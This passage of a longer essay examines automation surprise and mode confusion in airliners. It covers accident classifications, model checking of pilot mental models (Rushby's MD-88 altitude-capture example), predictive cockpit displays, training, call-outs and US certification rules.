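One classification puts slips and misconceptions by people and organisations in a separate group. Accidents do not always fit one category. The accidents at Schiphol and San Francisco each had features of both a systemic failure and an interaction breakdown.

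Fifteen commentaries followed. Mumaw argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows the automation's state, whether or not the automation has failed. Dekker and Woods warned of "wrong, strong and silent" automation. Other commentators objected to the separate category for human slips, because poor design or training often leads to slips. Chiou worried that the wording might let people blame operators, and Skraaning and Jamieson later changed some of it.

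Part of this disagreement was about purpose. Skraaning and Jamieson wanted a list of events they could reproduce in a simulator, and separating a failed sensor from a mistaken operator is practical for that. But an accident investigator who used the same list could easily read its categories as a judgement about who was at fault.

The debate also limits what a manufacturer can show by saying its automation did not fail. An engineer looking for a software fault and a pilot who had lost the autothrottle's speed control could reasonably disagree about whether the autothrottle at Schiphol had failed.

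### Does the coordination view predict anything?

"Coordination breakdown" could itself be one of the labels that Dekker and Hollnagel criticise, because almost any accident involving a pilot and an autopilot fits it afterwards. Skraaning and Jamieson raised a similar doubt about Dekker and Woods's account, which they found rich in stories but hard to turn into experiments.

The coordination view is only a label unless it predicts when surprises will increase. Woods and Sarter make such a prediction when they claim that giving automation more authority and autonomy without making it more observable leads to surprises. Researchers could test this by giving equally trained pilots the same automation with different displays. If displays that made the automation's behaviour easier to follow did not reduce surprises, the result would count against the coordination view. The over-automation view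 does not predict a difference, because the amount of automation would be the same.

Complacency research would also predict some benefit from a more noticeable display. The two explanations differ more clearly about pilots who are paying attention. In the 747-400 experiment, nine pilots looked at the relevant annunciation and still did not act on it. The coordination view explains this more naturally, because looking at the right annunciation should have kept a pilot safe if inattention were the whole problem. A supporter of the complacency model could reply that these pilots looked without taking the information in, and De Boer and Dekker accept that the model can accommodate this.

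The complacency model, unlike the coordination view, also predicts that people will monitor the automation differently if its pattern of failures changes, even when the displays and the pilots' knowledge stay the same. The 1993 experiment found this. However, De Boer and Dekker point out that researchers have not established a strong link between poor monitoring and how much people say they trust the automation. The change in monitoring is therefore better supported than the claim that excessive trust causes it.

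### Who is responsible?

The coordination view can explain which conditions combined to cause an accident, but it does not establish who had a duty to change them. To assign responsibility, an investigator or court also needs to know what each party knew, what it could have done and what others could reasonably expect of it.

In the 737 MAX accidents, the crews and the automation were working against each other, but Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Describing the accidents only as a breakdown in coordination would leave out Boeing's decision to withhold information the pilots needed. Similarly, a pilot who knowingly skipped a required check could still be responsible for that choice, even if a poor display made its consequences worse.

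Attributing the problem to many parties can also make it easier for each to do nothing. Woods and Sarter acknowledge that improvements would cost individual manufacturers, airlines or regulators money while benefiting the whole system, so each can argue that somebody else should pay. A manufacturer that changes a design may also face legal and financial risk, whereas it can defend an old design by saying that regulators have already approved it.

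## How can the gap be found in a design, and what narrows it?

A manufacturer can look for possible misunderstandings before an aircraft enters service. Test pilots can try a new design in a simulator, but they have time for only a small fraction of the situations that might arise. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes how a computer can check many more. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, starts with a simple description of the automation and another of what a pilot thinks it does.

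### Comparing two state machines

Each description is a state machine, made up of states, events, and rules for which state follows each event. The automation's states are combinations of active and armed modes. The events include pilot actions, such as pressing a mode button, and developments in the flight, such as approaching the selected altitude. The pilot's mental model usually has fewer states, because people leave out details that don't seem to matter.

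The search begins with the automation and the pilot's model in states that agree. If the automation is in state *m* and the pilot's model is in state *p*, an event moves the pair (*m*, *p*) to a new pair (*m′*, *p′*), where *m′* is the automation's actual new state and *p′* is the one the pilot expects. The computer tries every event from the starting pair, and then from every pair that follows, until it finds no new pairs. If the automation has 20 states and the pilot's model has five, there are at most 100 pairs, so the search always finishes.

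The designer also has to specify which pairs of states agree. The states don't have to match one for one, since a pilot can ignore some of the automation's inner workings and still predict what it will do. If the search reaches a pair that doesn't agree, the events leading to it form a scenario in which a pilot with that mental model would be wrong about the automation. This exhaustive search is called model checking, and computer scientists also use it to find faults in hardware.

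### An altitude capture that disappears

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the automatic level-off, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute in vertical speed mode.

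At 4,000 feet, the captain switched the autopilot to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot changed by itself to altitude capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly at the selected altitude. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

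In fact, the level-off had armed. It disarmed when altitude capture began, because capture mode would now level the aircraft off. When the captain turned the wheel, he cancelled capture mode, and nothing was left to stop the climb. If he had turned it a second earlier, he would have changed only the rate of climb.

The table gives a simplified version of the rules for this climb. The autopilot has four states, and the pilot's model has two.

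| Event | What the autopilot does | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft comes close to 5,000 feet | Changes from "climbing, level-off armed" to "capturing 5,000 feet" | Stays in "climbing, will stop at 5,000 feet" |
| The pilot changes the vertical speed | Changes from "capturing 5,000 feet" to "climbing, no limit", but if the level-off is still armed, only the rate changes | Stays in "climbing, will stop at 5,000 feet" |
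| The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Changes from "capturing 5,000 feet" to "holding 5,000 feet", but if there is no limit, keeps climbing | Changes to "holding 5,000 feet" |

Applying the events in the order in which they happened to the crew gives this sequence:

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the climb | Climbing, level-off armed | Climbing, will stop at 5,000 feet | Yes |
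| The aircraft comes close to 5,000 feet | Capturing 5,000 feet | Climbing, will stop at 5,000 feet | Yes, because both lead to a level-off |
| The pilot changes the vertical speed | Climbing, no limit | Climbing, will stop at 5,000 feet | No |
| The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Climbing, no limit | Holding 5,000 feet | No, and the altimeter now shows it |

The gap opened when the pilot turned the wheel, but the aircraft's behaviour did not show it until 5,000 feet. At 4,000 feet a minute, the crew had about 15 seconds to notice that the level-off was no longer armed. The only sign during that time was a blank space among the mode annunciations where "ALT" had been.

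Rushby wrote similar rules for a search program and gave it one condition to check, that the pilot's model should show a level-off as set exactly when the level-off is armed or capture mode is active. In 0.24 seconds, the program found the same sequence of events that had surprised the crew.

### Repairs that cause new surprises

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this problem by manually checking a description of the autopilot for indirect mode changes. They suggested keeping the level-off armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude, so that the altitude limit would remain if a pilot interrupted the capture. They warned that the change might conflict with something else the autopilot had to do.

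Rushby made the change, ran the search again and found a different mismatch. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed the level-off, while the pilot's model still had it armed. Rushby then changed the rules so that altitude hold only suspended the level-off.

The next search found a problem with the button that arms the level-off. In this version, pressing it a second time disarms the level-off. If the pilot did this after altitude capture had begun, the aircraft would still level off, although the pilot had just cancelled it. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during capture, and the search then found no mismatches.

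Each search took less than a quarter of a second, so a designer could check every repair this way. But the program can't determine which repair is best. For example, when the problem was that altitude hold disarmed the level-off, the designer could have changed the autopilot or taught pilots that it worked that way. Rushby thought several behaviours would have been reasonable.

### What the search cannot show

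The main limitation is that nobody can be sure pilots have the mental model the designer has written down. Rushby accepts this, and aims to find designs that conflict with reasonable expectations, not to describe any particular pilot's mind. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning even if only some pilots would have that expectation. But if the search finds no mismatch, the design is free of surprises only for a pilot who thinks as the designer assumed.

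Designers can choose better models by using evidence about real pilots. For example, Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World found that some pilots wrongly assumed all vertical navigation modes take their target altitudes from the stored flight plan. A designer could write this assumption as a state machine and look for situations where it would mislead a pilot. Rushby also suggests comparing the automation with its instruction manual, or with the mental model of a pilot who has just switched from another aircraft type.

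The description of the automation can be wrong too. Rushby doesn't know whether his rules match the real MD-88. Real autopilots also have many more modes and use continuous values such as altitude and speed, so a designer has to simplify the description before the search is practical. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu write in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that the method proves things about an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. The proof applies to the aircraft only if the simplification kept everything that mattered.

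Rushby's version also leaves out time. Its result is the same whether the captain turns the wheel a tenth of a second or several seconds after capture begins, so it can't show how often the problem would occur or whether a crew would notice it before 5,000 feet. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation that includes time, so each method can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

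Even a perfect mental model may not be enough if the displays leave out something the operator needs. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani set his car's cruise control to 40 miles an hour on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. He had forgotten the cruise control by the time he took his exit and lifted his foot to slow down. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car sped into an empty intersection.

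Nothing in the car showed Degani that the cruise control was still engaged. The controls looked the same whether it was engaged or merely switched on, but the car would behave differently when the driver lifted his foot. Even if Degani had known every rule of the system, he could not have predicted what it would do unless he remembered setting it. According to Rushby, Degani and Michael Heymann found an autopilot with a similar problem. A designer can search for such cases by looking for two states that have the same display but respond differently to the same action.

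Rushby tested whether a display could help a forgetful pilot. He first let the pilot's model switch at random to the wrong belief about the level-off, which caused many mismatches. He then added a light that was on whenever the level-off was armed, and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. With the light, the pilot always predicted the results of their own actions correctly. But the eye-tracking studies found that real pilots often don't check, so this shows only that the light gives enough information to a pilot who uses it.

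### Displays that show what will happen next

Woods and Sarter expected little from minor changes to the mode annunciations. They asked for new displays with three properties, which are easier to understand in terms of the MD-88 climb:

- The display should make changes noticeable. The crew would have seen that the level-off had been cancelled, instead of having to notice that a word was missing.
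- It should show the future. The crew would have seen that the aircraft was going to climb through 5,000 feet.
- It should form a pattern that pilots can check at a glance, without having to read several labels and combine them.

Boeing's green box around a new annunciation is meant to do the first of these, but it doesn't show how the mode change will affect the flight path.

Woods and Sarter's example of a successful display is the moving map, which shows the planned route and the aircraft's position on it. A pilot can quickly see whether the aircraft will turn towards the next waypoint. Woods and Sarter thought vertical navigation would probably need a similar picture of the climb or descent, seen from the side. They expected this to be harder to design, because the vertical path involves time as well as the aircraft's position in three dimensions.

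Displays of this kind, called vertical situation displays, are now in service on aircraft such as the Boeing 787 and the Airbus A350. How much they help with mode confusion depends on what they draw. A line that extends the aircraft's present path could have shown the Strasbourg crew that they were descending much too steeply. It would have helped the MD-88 crew less, because in any normal climb the line passes through the selected altitude until the aircraft starts to level off, whether or not the level-off is armed. To show whether it is armed, the display would have to draw the path the automation is going to fly.

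In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) examined reports that US airline crews sent to NASA in 2012 and found evidence that pilots need predictive displays. The automation had surprised the pilots in 234 of these reports, but only ten described surprise at a mode change itself. In 149 of the 234 (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Air traffic controllers noticed 63% of the departures from course before the pilots did.

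Many of these surprises began with something the pilots had entered, which the automation then carried out as programmed. A display of the resulting path might have let the pilots see the mistake earlier. But we can't tell from the reports how many surprises it would have prevented, because none of the crews had one.

Several researchers have designed new interfaces. Hutchins, in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, proposed a redesign based on pilots' need to understand modes, plan and select them, and anticipate the changes the automation makes by itself. Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, reviewed earlier redesigns and reported that a handful removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. These results are encouraging, but tests of a new interface don't show what would happen over years of airline flying.

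Despite these results, Mumaw found that the interfaces on the newest airliners had changed little. He gives economic reasons. Manufacturers want pilots to be able to move between versions of an aircraft without qualifying for a new type, and they want to avoid training costs and the risk that regulators will not approve a new design.

Mumaw's "plan B" is to leave the existing interface alone and add a separate display that interprets it. The display would use simple graphics to show what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Airlines could add it to aircraft already in service. It should help pilots who have forgotten a mode's rules, because they would no longer need to work out the aircraft's behaviour from its label. Mumaw has done some initial evaluation, but has not shown that the display reduces surprises in airline service. It would also be one more thing to look at in a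 busy cockpit, and it would have to show the automation's behaviour correctly in every situation.

Woods's What's Next diagram has a similar purpose. He proposes it for AI agents as well as automation generally, to show people what the software will do next while they still have time to change it. It is still a design idea and, unlike the moving map, has no record of airline use.

### The cost of more alerts

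Woods and Sarter suggest that displays also warn the crew when the automation is having difficulty controlling the aircraft, when it is close to the limit of what it can do, or when the pilot and the autopilot are moving the controls against each other. Such a warning could have helped the crews of China Airlines flights 006 and 140.

Choosing when such a warning should start is hard. A simple alarm sounds when a value crosses a threshold, which may be too late for the crew to prepare or so early that it sounds on many ordinary flights. For example, an alarm that sounded whenever the autopilot moved the stabiliser would sound so often that pilots would learn to ignore it. Woods and Sarter prefer feedback that grows stronger as the automation nears its limit.

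If manufacturers add an alarm after every accident, the alarms may hide one another. Each may be sensible on its own, but several together can distract a crew already dealing with an emergency. Woods and Sarter therefore want designers to test new warnings together with the existing ones, in realistic situations.

### Fewer modes and fewer indirect changes

Removing modes would give pilots less to learn and fewer chances to confuse one mode with another. The Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner. As Woods and Sarter point out, different airlines use different modes, so a manufacturer might remove one that some airline relied on.

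Giving equivalent modes the same name on every aircraft would help pilots who change types, but only if the modes behave identically. If they don't, a shared name could make pilots more confident in a wrong prediction.

Rushby suggests that designers measure the complexity of automation by finding the simplest mental model that correctly predicts its behavior in every situation. If even that model has too many states for a person to remember, the automation is too complex. Designers could then remove a mode or improve a display and measure how much simpler the model becomes. But researchers would still have to find out from pilots how many states are too many.

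Woods and Sarter give high priority to simplifying indirect mode changes and making them fit what pilots expect. Designers can't just remove the changes that protect the aircraft, such as the 737's switch from vertical speed to level change, but they have more freedom with side effects that protect nothing. The MD-88 captain, for example, wanted to climb faster and still stop at 5,000 feet, but the autopilot discarded that limit for no obvious safety reason.

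Changing the rules can also cause trouble in service, even if the new rules are better on paper. One reason is that pilots who know the old rules may be surprised by the new ones, especially if an airline flies both versions.

### Redirecting the automation

When the automation does something unexpected, pilots can try switching it off and flying by hand. Woods and Sarter consider this a poor way to share the work, because the pilot loses the automation's help just as the situation gets difficult. They want pilots to be able to correct part of what the automation is doing while it continues the rest. A pilot might make a general correction to the plan or take detailed control of one part of it. Supporting both is difficult because designers have to find out which kinds of control pilots would use.

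Existing airliners allow this to some extent, because a pilot can switch to the basic modes, as SKYbrary advises, and leave the autopilot flying.

The reports that Trippe and Mauro studied show that crews often recover without flying by hand. In the 200 cases where the researchers could tell, 45% of crews took manual control and 55% kept using automation. The choice depended partly on the mode:

| Automation in use when the surprise happened | Cases | Kept using it | Moved to the mode control panel | Flew by hand |
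|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical navigation | 72 | 32% | 22% | 42% |
| Lateral navigation | 36 | 56% | 14% | 22% |
| Mode control panel | 28 | 64% | Already using it | 32% |

Crews were most likely to fly by hand after trouble with vertical navigation, which is also what pilots report the most difficulty with in surveys. The figures can't show whether flying by hand works better than other kinds of recovery, because crews with a more urgent problem may have been more likely to disconnect the automation.

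### Calling out mode changes

When one pilot calls out a new mode, the other can object if it isn't what they expected. *FAA's AC great advice for dealing with the Pilot-COMPUTER Interface*, an article by the US aviation consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, describes the US regulator's current guidance on monitoring. The guidance advises pilots to check the annunciations after every change they make on the mode control panel, and to keep "mentally flying" the aircraft while the autopilot is on by predicting each turn or level-off before it happens.

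Pilots need the prediction so that they can compare the annunciation with it. Under Flight Safety Foundation guidance, pilots should be able to answer three questions at any time: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing that, and what they have planned for it to do next.

The MD-88 climb shows why the last question is necessary. A procedure that covered only the active mode would not have revealed the problem, because after the captain turned the vertical speed wheel, the active mode was vertical speed, as he expected. To find the problem, he also had to check the armed modes and notice that there were none.

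Woods and Sarter doubt that simply telling pilots to look harder or call out changes directs their attention effectively. The airline crews in the 737 experiment often left out call-outs without obvious harm, which gives this doubt some support. Call-outs also take time and are hardest to make during a busy approach, when several modes may change while a controller is talking. They are worth keeping because they need no new equipment, but they depend on the same attention that failed in the first place.

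### Training for unusual situations

Trippe and Mauro want pilots to learn what each mode controls, where it gets its data and its targets, and what it does when it reaches a target. They don't think pilots need to understand the engineering inside the automation. A pilot who knew that altitude capture replaces the armed level-off would have a reason to leave the vertical speed wheel alone for a few seconds.

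Pilots also have to use this knowledge in flight, and a pilot who knows a rule can still miss a mode change. For Boeing's programme in 2000, Mumaw listed separate recommendations for teaching pilots how the automation works and for teaching them to monitor it, and also recommended changing the interface and the flight management system.

Woods and Sarter argue for practice in realistic simulated flights, especially in unusual situations where standard recipes don't work. Pilots told them about crews who stayed too long in a mode that wasn't doing what they wanted, when a simpler one would have worked. Practice could teach pilots to switch sooner, and it could reveal gaps in their knowledge that routine flights hide.

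Simulator time is limited because every hour costs money and keeps pilots away from flying passengers, so an airline may have to choose between practising an unusual mode change and an engine failure. Woods and Sarter note that teaching only the basic modes can leave pilots to learn the hardest parts alone. They recommend that pilots continue practising throughout their careers after the initial course, using cheaper training devices for some of it.

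Trippe and Mauro also think that new training methods need testing. Their reports show that pilots' mistakes contributed to many surprises, but they don't show that a particular course would prevent them. A fair test would give one group of pilots the new training and another the usual training, then compare how the two groups handled situations they hadn't practised.

Some remedies lie outside the cockpit. Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 of their cases. The pilots' own actions triggered it in 140 of these, and in 73 of those the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Simpler arrival procedures with fewer late changes would give crews less to reprogram near the ground, although controllers sometimes have to reroute flights to keep aircraft apart.

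### What is in use and what rules require

The main US certification rules are two sections of the airworthiness standards for large airliners. Section 25.1329, which dates from 2006, requires the automation's displays to show the current mode, any armed modes, and changes between modes, including those the automation makes itself. It does not accept a switch's position alone as enough. Section 25.1302, from 2013, requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously in ways that matter to the crew's tasks, and to allow the crew to intervene appropriately. European rules contain similar requirements.

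These rules set goals but let manufacturers choose the design. A manufacturer can use short text labels to meet the requirement to show mode changes, even though pilots often miss such labels. The table shows the status of each remedy in 2025 and 2026.

| Remedy | Status |
|---|---|
| Annunciations of active and armed modes | In service, and US and European rules require them |
| Vertical situation displays | In service on some airliners |
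| Interpreter display and integrated mode management interface | Research designs |
| What's Next diagram | A proposal |
| Comparing state machines | A research method that designers can use, but neither US rule requires it by name |
| Fewer modes and indirect changes | Up to each manufacturer, as neither US rule limits the number of modes |
| Checking the annunciations after each change | US guidance recommends it, and airlines write their own procedures |
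| Practice in unusual situations | In use, but airlines differ in how much time they give it |

New certification rules also take a long time to reach the whole fleet. Airliners often stay in service for decades, and a manufacturer developing a new version of an old type can often certify the unchanged parts under older rules. Pilots will therefore fly with older interfaces for many years, even if a manufacturer adopts a better one now.
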